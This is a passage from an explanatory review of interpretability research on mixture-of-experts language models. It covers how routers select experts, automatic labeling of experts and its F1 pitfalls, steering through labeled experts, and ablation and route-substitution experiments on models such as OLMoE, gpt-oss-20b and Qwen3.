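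The difference was large in the first and last layers and much smaller in the middle. Most exceptions were languages that a model handled badly. OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, handled most of the tested languages badly. In the middle layers, languages routed more like English also tended to have higher reading-comprehension scores. The correlation between a language's routing distance from English and its accuracy was between −0.95 and −0.80 in OLMoE, and between −0.60 and −0.40 in gpt-oss-20b.

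This is the best evidence here that routing can follow meaning rather than vocabulary. A Chinese passage shares almost no tokens with its English translation, so we would have no reason to expect a router that used only token identity to send them to similar experts.

Bandarkar and colleagues found the opposite pattern for subject matter when they compared math and medical texts in English with general English passages. Routing differed most in the middle layers, though less than it did between languages. They also looked for specialized experts, which a model selected much more often for one kind of text than for the general passages. With a threshold of 30 percentage points, no expert in any of the four models specialized both in other languages and in math or medicine.

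These subject differences also seem to matter for performance. Bandarkar and colleagues identified the middle-layer experts that three of the models favored for math in English. They then raised those experts' scores, or forced their selection, on math questions in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. Doing the same in layers slightly outside the middle range made performance worse.

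### How far the studies conflict

OLMoE is a useful test case because it appears in several of these studies. Its developers found experts that specialized strongly in particular sources of text. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that OLMoE's top eight experts were nearly the same across all nine MMLU domains, with an average overlap of 0.87. Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. The developers counted every token in documents as different as LaTeX papers, code and books, so subject, vocabulary and format all varied together. Wang, Xu and colleagues measured only the last token of exam questions in the same format, so little varied except the subject. Format may also explain part of the difference in the multilingual study, where the math and medical texts were mostly questions and instructions, unlike the general passages.

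Layer depth accounts for more of the disagreement. Studies of the first layer will mostly find that routing depends on the token, while studies of the last layer may mostly find an effect of the coming output. If the text's subject matters most in the middle layers, averaging over all layers would hide some of its influence.

Other differences come from the choice of baseline. Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. They divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by its share of the whole corpus, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. Most ratios were close to 1, although a few experts strongly preferred sources such as GitHub or arXiv. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the expert's selection rate on that source divided by its overall selection rate, so it contains nearly the same information as OLMoE's percentages.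 The two reports differ in whether they emphasize the few experts with large differences or the many without them. The number of experts also matters, because an evenly used expert in Mixtral can't have a ratio above 4, even if it receives every token from a source, while the limit in OLMoE or gpt-oss-20b is 8.

Short samples can also exaggerate differences, because neighboring tokens are not independent. In Mixtral's middle layer, Jiang and colleagues found that consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. A thousand tokens from one article therefore give much less evidence about a subject than a thousand tokens from a thousand articles.

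The evidence is fairly consistent except on how much context matters. OpenMoE's routing seems to have depended on context far less than gpt-oss-20b's does. Routers respond to whatever distinguishes hidden states at their own depth, and the text's subject is one of several such differences, though usually not the strongest.

### Reading a table of routing frequencies

Suppose a model selects expert 12 at one layer for 30% of the medical tokens in a sample and 12% of all other tokens. If the sample is large and varied, this shows that medical texts differ from the others in some way that affects that layer's router. It doesn't show whether the cause is the subject, the vocabulary or the format.

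Vocabulary is the easiest of these to check. This involves calculating how often each token reaches expert 12 in nonmedical text, then averaging these rates, weighted by each token's frequency in medical text. If the average is 28%, vocabulary accounts for nearly all of the difference. If it is 13%, routing depends on something in the context, and the next step would be to compare medical and nonmedical texts in the same format.

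The table also counts selections regardless of weight, so expert 12 could have the smallest weight of all the selected experts on every medical token.

An expert that is often selected for medical text may still process mostly other text. The model selects expert 12 for 30% of medical tokens and 12% of other tokens. If 2% of all tokens are medical, then medical tokens sent to expert 12 make up 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 of all tokens, and other tokens sent there make up 0.98 × 0.12 ≈ 0.118. Only about 5% of the tokens that reach expert 12 are therefore medical, and someone who guessed that a token was medical because it went to expert 12 would be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

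## Whether an expert can be described by a label

Calling expert 12 "the medical expert" implies that someone who knew the label could predict when the expert will be active. Researchers now write and test such labels automatically. Two studies from 2026 did this for experts in OLMoE, among other models, and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

### How automatic labeling works

The procedure has three steps:

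1. Run a large amount of text through the model and collect passages on which the expert was active, with the relevant tokens highlighted.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model, called the explainer, and ask it to describe what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a second language model, called the scorer, with a mixture of new passages. The scorer guesses which of them made the expert active.

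The usual measure of success is F1. Precision is the share of passages marked "active" that really were active, and recall is the share of active passages that the scorer marked. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A label that is too narrow has low recall, and one that is too broad has low precision. The result also depends heavily on which passages researchers collect in the first step.

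### Labels from an expert's strongest moments

Herbst and colleagues began with the neurons inside experts. They chose 58 concepts, such as whether a token is a verb or part of a LaTeX fraction, and trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from only a few neurons. They tested 12 models, six with experts and six without. A single neuron in the best expert was often enough for a nearly perfect F1, while the models without experts often needed many neurons. The advantage was largest in models that run a small share of their experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, and smaller in Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts.

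Part of this advantage may come from the method. For each concept, they kept the best result across all layers and experts, so they chose from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but only 32 feed-forward networks in OLMo-7B, the comparison model. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. If 95% of those tokens were verbs, a classifier that always answered "verb" would have an F1 of 0.97.

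An expert isn't necessarily readable even if all its neurons are. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, so it could respond to 1,024 unrelated concepts even if each neuron responded to only one. Herbst and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the router sends each expert a restricted set of tokens, and they tested this on whole experts.

They took a random 32-token passage from each document until they had 2 million tokens. For each expert, they ranked the passages by the length of the expert's largest contribution to any token in the passage, and kept the top 40. The explainer received 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. The scorer received 10 of the remaining 20, mixed with 10 passages on which other experts in the same layer were highly active.

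Most labels for experts in 14 layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen often exceeded 0.9.

Many of the labels describe narrow tasks. Expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and its label had a perfect score. An expert in the layer before it completes the jargon of role-playing games, and one in Qwen completes the names of Iranian provinces and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts do narrow tasks, rather than specializing in broad subjects or acting as simple token detectors.

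To check this without using labels, they grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens. They then measured how much the tokens each expert receives, and the tokens it makes more likely, differ from the average for its layer. A score of 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap.

| Label of the expert | Tokens received, 10 clusters | Tokens received, 5,000 clusters | Tokens promoted, 10 clusters | Tokens promoted, 5,000 clusters |
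|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The bracket expert receives a fairly ordinary mixture of tokens but promotes a very unusual mixture, so a table of the tokens sent to it would not show its specialty. Finer clusters tend to raise any expert's score somewhat. But an expert that promoted all the words of one broad subject evenly would score about as high with 10 clusters as with 5,000, if one of the 10 matched the subject.

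### Labels that score well and mislead

The third expert in the table has the label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", which had an F1 of 0.88. Herbst and colleagues looked more closely and found that the expert responds to fragments of words, such as "iy" and "aw", and promotes fragments with similar spelling. One of the passages that activated it was about GuruFocus, a financial website. The label predicted the expert's activity well because such fragments are common in those names, but it was wrong about what activates the expert.

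The explainer's label can also describe only the most common case. It labeled one expert as completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the expert's 20 passages. The expert also completes file paths and ordinary words such as "jungle". The label had a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.3, for an F1 of 0.46.

Other labels are too similar to identify one expert. In an early layer of ERNIE, one label is "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms" and another is "Mid-word tokens within technical terms, URLs, and proper nouns". Both may be accurate, but a reader with only the labels couldn't tell which of the two experts would be active.

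### From a label to a predicted word

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labels predict what experts do to the output. They picked ten experts at random from each of three OLMoE layers and had a language model write 20 test sentences from each label, without seeing how the expert behaved on them. Each sentence has a trigger, where the expert should be active, and a target, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

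They then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score. In most cases, the labeled expert was among the top eight. This is easier to achieve than it appears, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raised the score would be in the top eight.

On sentences written for other experts, the router left out the labeled expert 80% of the time. This is roughly what we would expect if the sentence had nothing to do with the expert, since an evenly used OLMoE expert is left out for 87.5% of tokens. The contrast with the matching sentences is therefore good evidence that the labels predict selection.

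Herbst and colleagues say this confirms the labels causally, but they didn't remove or change any expert in the test. Other experts may have promoted the same word just as strongly, so the test doesn't show that the labeled expert was necessary.

### Experts with several unrelated uses

Lasy and colleagues instead asked what makes the router select an expert. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder. Zhuo and colleagues used it to split the outputs of expert layers into learned features, but Lasy and colleagues applied it to hidden states. Many of the resulting features are easy to describe, such as "names of electronic components". The autoencoders for OLMoE had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token, and those for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072.

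For each token, they calculated an expert's margin, which is its router score minus the score it has to beat to be selected. They estimated how much each active feature added to the margin, then rated the feature by subtracting its average contribution on other tokens from its average on tokens the expert received. A feature that added 0.8 on average on tokens the expert received and 0.3 on other tokens would be rated 0.5. They assigned each feature to at most one expert.

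They then took each expert's 20 highest-rated features, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. If the features were random and the clusters equally large, they would cover about

50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters. The actual averages were 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than random ones, but not nearly as closely as a single subject would require.

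The count is crude and could err in either direction. A broad subject such as medicine might cover several clusters, and the method counts 20 features equally even if three of them matter far more than the rest. But if some clusters are larger than others, random features would cover fewer than 16.6, so the experts may be closer to random than they look.

Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b shows what such a mixture looks like. The description that Lasy and colleagues obtained for it includes

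- injuries and medical conditions, especially forms of the word "bruise";
- code, mathematical notation and legal citations;
- the last parts of brand names and technical terms;
- electronic components, such as diodes and resistors.

This expert had the largest weight on hospital notes and also on a patent for a rectifier. Someone who saw it only on the hospital notes could easily call it the medical expert, a label that would be badly wrong for the patent. Another expert responds both to C preprocessor instructions and to herbs and spices.

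Lasy and colleagues suggest that such combinations are useful to the model. Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so topics have to share experts. Two topics that rarely occur together, such as bruises and diodes, can do so with little interference. Lasy and colleagues argue this by analogy with neurons, which seem to combine unrelated concepts for the same reason, and didn't test it directly.

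### Descriptions built from many features

If an expert has many uses, its strongest passages may cover only one or two of them. Lasy and colleagues therefore built each description from 45 features. For each feature, they gave the explainer passages where the feature was active, including some where the router selected the expert and some where it did not. The explainer then combined its findings into one description.

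They tested the descriptions on 15 passages with tokens that the router sent to the expert and 85 without any such tokens. The table gives the average F1 for these descriptions and for two alternatives. The last row is the F1 a scorer would get by marking every passage as active.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Description from 45 features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Label by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
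| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

On OLMoE, labels from the strongest passages did worse than a simple list of tokens. About 19% of the labels scored zero because they were too narrow.

The feature-based descriptions are better but still unreliable. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, precision averaged 0.47 and recall 0.64. In a set of 100 passages, that means finding about 10 of the 15 active ones and wrongly marking about 11 of the other 85. The descriptions are also long. Going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens to each description but raised its score by only 0.03.

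Mistakes by the scorer probably don't explain the low scores. Two people judged 150 of the passages, and they agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the scorer 86% of the time.

### Why the scores differ so much

A label from the strongest passages typically scores above 0.8 in one study and about 0.3 in the other. Much of the difference comes from the proportion of active passages. A scorer that always answers "active" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of active passages, p, so its F1 is

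2p / (1 + p)

A useless label could score 0.67 when half the passages are active and 0.26 when 15% are. The 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues report is therefore only moderately above what such a label could achieve.

The balance also affects useful labels. Suppose a scorer using such a label marks 80% of active passages correctly and 20% of inactive ones incorrectly.

| | 10 active, 10 inactive | 15 active, 85 inactive |
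|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked active | 8 | 12 |
| Wrongly marked active | 2 | 17 |
| Active but missed | 2 | 3 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.55 even though the label and the scorer's error rates are the same in both columns. Conversely, the average precision and recall of the feature-based descriptions would give an F1 of about 0.72 on a balanced test. Lasy and colleagues warn against comparing the two studies' scores directly.

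Balance can't explain everything, since 0.31 is well below 0.55. The scorer's instructions were also stricter in the second study, where a highlighted token had to do more than resemble one in the description. The most important remaining difference is probably that Herbst and colleagues drew their active passages from those where each expert was most strongly active, whereas Lasy and colleagues accepted any passage with a token that the router had sent to the expert.

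### An expert's peak and its ordinary work

An evenly used OLMoE expert would receive about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens in the first study. Its top 40 passages contain at most 1,280 tokens, or about 0.5% of the 250,000. The label comes from this sample, and the scorer tests it on passages from the same sample, so a high score is almost no evidence that the label fits the other 99.5%.

Those few tokens may still matter more than most, because the expert changes the hidden state most on them. A label based on the strongest passages is a sensible starting point for someone looking for the part of a model that closes LaTeX brackets. But someone using a top-route explanation usually starts from an output and then looks up which expert had the largest weight. The token is then likely to be a more typical one for that expert, and the label may not hold for it.

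Lasy and colleagues have the opposite problem, since they count a token the expert barely affected as much as one it transformed. A useful compromise would be to measure what share of an expert's total contribution falls on tokens that fit its label. Neither paper reports this, or tests whether a label predicts when the expert will have the largest weight, rather than when it will be selected or make a large contribution.

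One alternative is to label the whole sequence of experts that a token passes through. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) builds on evidence that such paths have a single meaning even though individual experts don't. For example, a colon follows different paths in a clock time, before a list and in a type annotation in code. The title of *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) summarizes the same idea ("polysemantic" means having several unrelated meanings). Paths can be much narrower than experts partly because there are so many of them. If we count only the leader in each of OLMoE's 16 layers, there are 64¹⁶ possible paths, or about 8 × 10²⁸. A label for one path describes little of what any single expert on it does.

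### Routers that compare tokens with anchors

Some researchers try to build models whose experts are readable from the start. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, gave each expert a learned vector called an anchor. The router scores expert i by the cosine similarity between its anchor aᵢ and the hidden state h, multiplied by a learned number τ:

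sᵢ = τ (h · aᵢ) / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖)

They compared the cosine router with an ordinary linear router in small four-layer models with 256 experts per layer, using the same data and training method and three random seeds for each. The linear router had slightly lower perplexity with one training schedule (12.45 against 12.57), and the cosine router did with the other (12.52 against 12.57).

Experts were about equally specialized under cosine and linear routing. A separate text-embedding model rated how similar each expert's 20 most typical tokens were to one another. When training began with one expert per token, the average similarity was 0.362 for cosine routing and 0.361 for linear routing. When it began with two, the figures were 0.326 and 0.325. The training schedule therefore affected similarity far more than the type of router did.

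Three language models also rated the coherence of the experts' typical tokens from 1 to 10, with the router's identity hidden. The two mixture-of-experts models had 2,041 experts in use between them. The cosine router's average was only 0.12 to 0.18 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The raters classified 44% to 54% of the experts as specialists in syntax, such as punctuation or suffixes, and only 18% to 37% as specialists in a topic.

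Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that cosine routing is still easier to inspect, because each decision comes from a similarity to a known anchor. The benefit seems modest, since a linear router also scores each expert with an inner product between the hidden state and a learned vector. Some assignments in their example sentence are neat, such as "film" going to an expert for words about films with a weight of 0.95. But 0.19 of the weight for "positive" goes to an expert for the names of months, and the similarity between the token's vector and that expert's anchor doesn't explain why.

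### Steering a model through labeled experts

In a second study, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, made each expert as simple as possible. It reads the hidden state along one direction, d, and writes along another, u:

E(h) = u · f(d · h)

where f is a fixed nonlinear function that returns a single number. Since the output always lies along u, they could label an expert without any passages, by finding the ten words whose scores u raises most. One expert's words include "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome", and another's include "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

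They call these experts "monosemantic by construction", meaning that each has one meaning. But when they inspected all 8,192 experts, only about 15% had ten words from one clear category, and about 65% were moderately polysemantic. A single direction can raise the scores of unrelated words, so a simple label may not describe even a simple expert.

Ternovtsii and Bilak tested the clear labels by changing the model as it ran. They moved a token toward the labeled expert in the router's space, prevented the router from selecting that expert, or replaced the expert's output direction. The table shows the relative change in the total probability of words in the labeled category.

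| Change to the model | Words about time | Geographic words |
|---|---|---|
| Move the token toward the expert (median) | +321% | +56% |
| Block the expert | −34% | −23% |
| Replace the expert's output direction | Not reported | −46% |

This is stronger evidence than a good F1 score, because changing the expert changed the output as the label predicted. Replacing the geographic expert's output direction also had no effect on unrelated prompts. But blocking the expert for number words or the one for connectives such as "moreover" changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected either expert on the test prompts.

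The largest effects are the hardest to attribute to one expert. Moving a token toward one expert changes its similarity to all 1,024 experts in the layer, so many of them may gain or lose weight. When Ternovtsii and Bilak steered toward both a time expert and a geographic expert in the same layer, the increase for time words fell from 567% to 41%. Blocking a single expert isolates its effect better. They blocked random experts as a control and found no effect, but the router would hardly ever have selected those experts anyway. Blocking a different expert that the router had selected would be a fairer comparison.

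Steering also worked in a model with a linear router, so it doesn't require cosine routing. All these models had fewer than 100 million parameters and learned only from Wikipedia text. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't claim that the results extend to larger models or more complex experts.

### Very many small experts

If experts have mixed uses because topics outnumber them, adding experts should make each one more specialized. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports such an effect in image classification. In a model with 32 experts, one processed pictures of alligators, limousines and a quilt. The researchers measured this mixing by calculating which classes would lose accuracy without each expert. An expert with a single use would affect only one class, and the experts came steadily closer to this as their number rose from 32 to 1,024.

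*Monet* takes this much further in a language model, with 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many separate networks would normally be impractical, but Monet builds its experts from shared parts, so its parameter count grows only with the square root of the number of experts. Some experts seem to specialize in abilities such as writing Python or producing toxic text, and an explanation of *Monet* describes selectively removing such abilities while largely preserving the model's general performance.

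Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that wide networks with few active neurons tend to be easier to interpret. They treat an expert layer as one very wide network in which the router keeps most neurons inactive.

Lasy and colleagues object that this design needs more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computation, and more than leading open models typically have. In *a research bet on sae like expert architectures*, a developer building on Monet calls the approach a bet that may fail.

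An expert that does only one small thing is easier to label, but its label may be less sufficient to explain the layer's output. If the layer has to add up many such experts to process a token, the one with the largest weight will usually account for less of the output.

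## What happens when experts are removed or swapped

A routing record lists the experts that ran on each token, with their weights. Even an exact record only describes what happened. "Expert 12 caused this answer" means that the model would not have given this answer without expert 12, so it is a claim about an intervention, such as removing expert 12 or replacing it with another expert.

Routing weights alone can't show whether the top-weighted expert contributed to an answer, because the router and the rest of the model work from the same hidden state. Suppose expert 12 gets the largest weight whenever a text is about chemistry, and the model usually gets chemistry questions right. The information that the text is about chemistry also reaches the answer through the residual stream, the attention heads and the other experts. Expert 12 could therefore get the largest weight on every correct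 chemistry answer without contributing to any of them.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, describe the difference using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Its first rung covers statements about what tends to occur together, and its second covers what happens when someone changes something. They argue that researchers often use first-rung evidence for second-rung claims, as in the debate over attention weights. The same habit matters in practice for experts, because engineers who shrink models often rank experts by routing statistics and delete the lowest-ranked.

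### Removing one expert at a time

Engmann and colleagues tested four such statistics, each computed for an expert over a whole collection of text:

- how often the router selects it;
- the average size of its activations;
- its average gate weight when selected;
- how much its activations vary.

For each test, they took 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position, they ranked the active experts by one of the statistics, set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero, and recorded how much the next-token loss rose. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked expert. If the statistic identifies important experts, removing the highest-ranked one should usually raise the loss more than removing the lowest-ranked one. They ran 60 of these tests, covering five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite).

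The measure of success was Cohen's d, the average difference in damage divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It stayed below 0.23 in all 60 tests, and no result passed both significance tests after correction for the number of tests.

They also ranked the experts by their gate weights on the token itself, as a top-route explanation does. This ranking predicted the damage only in OLMoE's last layer, with a d of 0.231. If the differences followed a normal distribution, the top-weighted expert would matter more than the bottom-weighted one on about 59% of tokens, compared with 50% by chance.

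With 200 tokens, the 95% intervals around these figures extend about 0.14 in each direction, so a measured d of 0.10 is compatible with anything from −0.04 to 0.24. Engmann and colleagues therefore claim only that no statistic had a reliably positive effect, not that the effects are zero.

The detailed results suggest that at least one effect isn't zero. The d for activation size was positive in 14 of its 15 tests, with an average of 0.065. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if activation size were unrelated to importance, although the tests may share some tokens and so may not be fully independent. But the tendency is too weak to show whether a particular expert mattered on a particular token.

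Gate weight may also have less of an advantage than the paper suggests. In the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, the variation in an expert's activations had a d of 0.222, which the paper dismisses as noise because a second significance test gave a p-value of 0.036. The same test gave 0.019 for the gate-weight result in OLMoE, which also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01. The two results are about equally strong, and a stricter reader would reject both.

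### Harmless on average

In another experiment on OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed several of the eight active experts at once, choosing those with the highest gate weights. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats, over 500 token positions. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 15 is the last.

| Layer | Top expert removed | Top two removed | Top four removed | Top seven removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
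| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

In the five layers tested between 0 and 9, running only the lowest-weighted expert raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats. This explains why a model still works after engineers delete experts by almost any rule, since in those layers even a random choice does little harm.

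In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431 nats, which is a 54% increase in perplexity. Tian, Xu and Li found that running only the top-weighted expert in that layer raised the loss by 0.231 nats. The two studies used different text, but the comparison suggests that the top-weighted expert is a much better substitute for the full set than the eighth expert is, though still a poor one.

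The effect varied widely between tokens. With seven experts removed, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats in every layer tested, including the last, so the loss rose very little, if at all, on at least half the tokens. But on the worst 5% of tokens in the last layer, the loss rose by at least 2.63 nats, so the probability of the actual next token fell to a fourteenth of its former value or less. On the worst 5% in layer 9, that probability fell by at least half, and in layer 0 by at least a third.

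An explanation is usually about a particular answer, so the average is the wrong figure to use. If a 200-token answer resembled the test text, about ten of its tokens would be in the worst 5%, and one of them might be the name or number the user asked for.

### Why a missing expert may not be missed

Removing an expert can leave the output unchanged even when the expert contributed to it. Suppose an expert adds 2 to the score of the correct word, and a later layer adds whatever is still needed to bring the score to 3. The later layer adds 1 when the expert is present and 3 when it is removed, so the final score is the same. The expert therefore fails the necessity test, even though it supplied two thirds of the score in the original run.

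The other active experts can provide the same kind of backup within the layer. If either of two experts is enough to make the answer certain, removing one changes nothing but removing both changes a lot, so a test that removes experts one at a time would miss both. Removing them in groups helps, but a layer with eight active experts has 255 possible groups, and this would still miss a backup in another layer.

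Engmann and colleagues found that experts in Qwen1.5-MoE with larger gate weights also tended to change the layer's output more, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.74 across five layers. But the size of that change predicted an expert's importance for the model's final scores much less well, with a correlation of 0.08 in the first layer and between 0.28 and 0.39 in the others. A large gate weight is therefore decent evidence that an expert changes the hidden state a lot, but later computation absorbs or redirects much of that change.

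### Zeroing and replacing

Two experimenters can remove the same expert and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a layer gives experts A and B weights of 0.5 each. A outputs (4, 0) and B outputs (0, 2), so the blend is (2, 1). Expert C is next in the router's ranking and would output (4, 1).

| What happens to expert A | New blend |
|---|---|
| Set its output to zero | (0, 1) |
| Set it to zero and give its weight to B | (0, 2) |
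| Replace it with C at the same weight | (2, 1.5) |

If the answer depends on the first coordinate, zeroing A makes it look essential, but replacing it makes it look dispensable. Both results are correct, because zeroing tests whether the layer's output depends on A's contribution, and replacement tests whether another expert can supply the same contribution.

Zeroing an expert also changes the length of the layer's output vector, which can itself do damage. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, found signs of this in two models with shared experts. They gave each model the same questions with and without a worked example, and measured how consistently the routers chose the same experts in both cases. Removing the shared experts' output reduced this consistency most, adding a random vector reduced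 it less, and replacing the output's content while keeping its length reduced it least. So some of the damage from zeroing an expert may come from the change in length rather than the loss of the expert's knowledge.

The same study shows why a swap needs a random control. Caruzzo and colleagues split the worked example's effect on each layer's output into a part due to the changed gate weights, with the hidden state held fixed, and a part due to the changed hidden state. They injected each part separately into three models and counted how often the most likely next token changed. The gate-weight part changed it 3.1–4.0% of the time, but random vectors of the same length produced 58–74% as many changes. Most of the gate-weight effect therefore came from the size of the disturbance rather than from what the newly favored experts contributed. Direction mattered far more for the hidden-state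 part, where the true vector had 5.6 to 80 times the effect of a random one.

Changed routes can still do harm. Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, simulated a common way of saving memory, which stores the attention mechanism's keys and values with four bits per number. The rounding errors send some tokens to different experts. In OLMoE, about 31% of the damage from these errors came through the changed routes, or 23% in a preregistered rerun, so most of it reached the output in some other way.

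### Removing a whole family of experts

If other experts can take over when one is removed, a subject might still depend on a group of experts. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested this in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* on Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and selects eight of 128 experts per token. For each of three languages and three abilities, they picked the 16 experts that the router favored most on relevant text compared with other text. They published these groups and their predictions before removing any experts.

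They removed a family by preventing the router from selecting its experts, so it used the next experts in the ranking instead. A family counted as a module if removing it damaged its own subject more than removing 16 random experts did, and damaged every related subject at most a third as much as its own. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats. The random threshold is the average damage from about ten random removals plus two standard deviations.

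| Family | Own subject | Random threshold | Worst side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (math) |
| Math | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | Not reported |

Only the Arabic family clearly passed. Removing it raised the perplexity of Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. Spanish and math also passed at face value, but not once Salomone and colleagues allowed for statistical uncertainty. Removing any family except general reasoning damaged its own subject more than removing random experts did, so the routing record contained some causal information. But it mostly failed to show that the damage would stay within the subject.

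The conclusions also depended on the measure of damage. Spanish looked like a separate module on one collection of texts but not on Wikipedia. Removing the code family made the text of programming problems much harder to predict, yet the model solved as many of 60 such problems as before. With so few problems, a small loss of ability could easily have gone unnoticed.

Experts that received a heavy share of the routing weren't essential either. Salomone and colleagues blocked up to 32 of the experts most widely used across subjects, and accuracy on a general exam fell by only about 11 percentage points, with no sudden collapse. The standing committees described earlier may therefore not be essential, since Wang, Xu and colleagues identified them from routing weights alone. But the exam had only 80 questions, and Command A+ was not one of the models in which Wang, Xu and colleagues found committees.

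The study's design may have made specialization harder to find, because it seems to have defined each family as a set of 16 expert numbers and blocked those same numbers in every layer. An expert's number has no meaning outside its own layer, so expert 30 in one layer may have nothing in common with expert 30 in the next. Choosing families separately for each layer might have produced more modules.

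### Comparing the router's choice with 32 alternatives

Removing the selected experts tests whether the model needs them. Yoon and colleagues instead asked whether those experts were a good choice. Their main experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B on 100 hard math problems. For each problem, they kept one model-written solution that reached the correct answer.

At each token in these solutions, they

1. took the 32 experts with the highest router scores in the last layer;
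2. added random noise to the scores and selected the top eight (the model's usual number), repeating this to get 32 alternative sets;
3. ran the model with each alternative, recomputing the gate weights;
4. recorded the probability that each set gave to the token the model had actually written next.

Together with the router's own choice, this gives 33 routes, each a set of eight experts, that all require the same amount of computation. They classed tokens as confident if the average probability over the alternatives was above 0.9, fragile if it was 0.5 or less, and ambiguous if it was in between.

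| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's choice was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability under the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability under the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

On confident tokens, the router's set of experts was often the best, but the best set improved the probability by only 0.2 percentage points. So for nearly four fifths of the tokens, the exact set of experts that ran was not necessary for the prediction, at least in the last layer.

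On fragile tokens, where the choice matters a great deal, the router's set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% expected by chance. However, it ranked among the top ten on 36.7% of these tokens, slightly more often than the 30.3% expected by chance, so it looks more like an ordinary choice than a bad one. It is probably rarely the best because the alternatives are random variations on it. Some turn out much better and some much worse, while the original tends to stay in the middle.

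The 60.6% is also inflated by hindsight, because Yoon and colleagues picked the best route after seeing the next token. Suppose the 33 probabilities on a fragile token were normally distributed with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest would then average about 61%, even if nothing in the hidden state could have identified it in advance. The better route exists inside the model, but a router has to choose without knowing the next token.

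A route can also give the written token a higher probability without being better. If a solution could continue equally well with "so" or "thus" and the model happened to write "so", a route that favors "so" scores higher than one that favors "thus". Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have written some of the tokens by luck in this way.

Three other models showed a similar pattern. On fragile tokens, the router chose the best set of experts 0.6% of the time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 1.8% in gpt-oss-20b and 6.4% in OLMoE, and the best route added 12 to 25 percentage points. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gain from the best route grew from 11.4 points in the first layer to 20.4 in the last, so the choice of experts again mattered most in the last layer.

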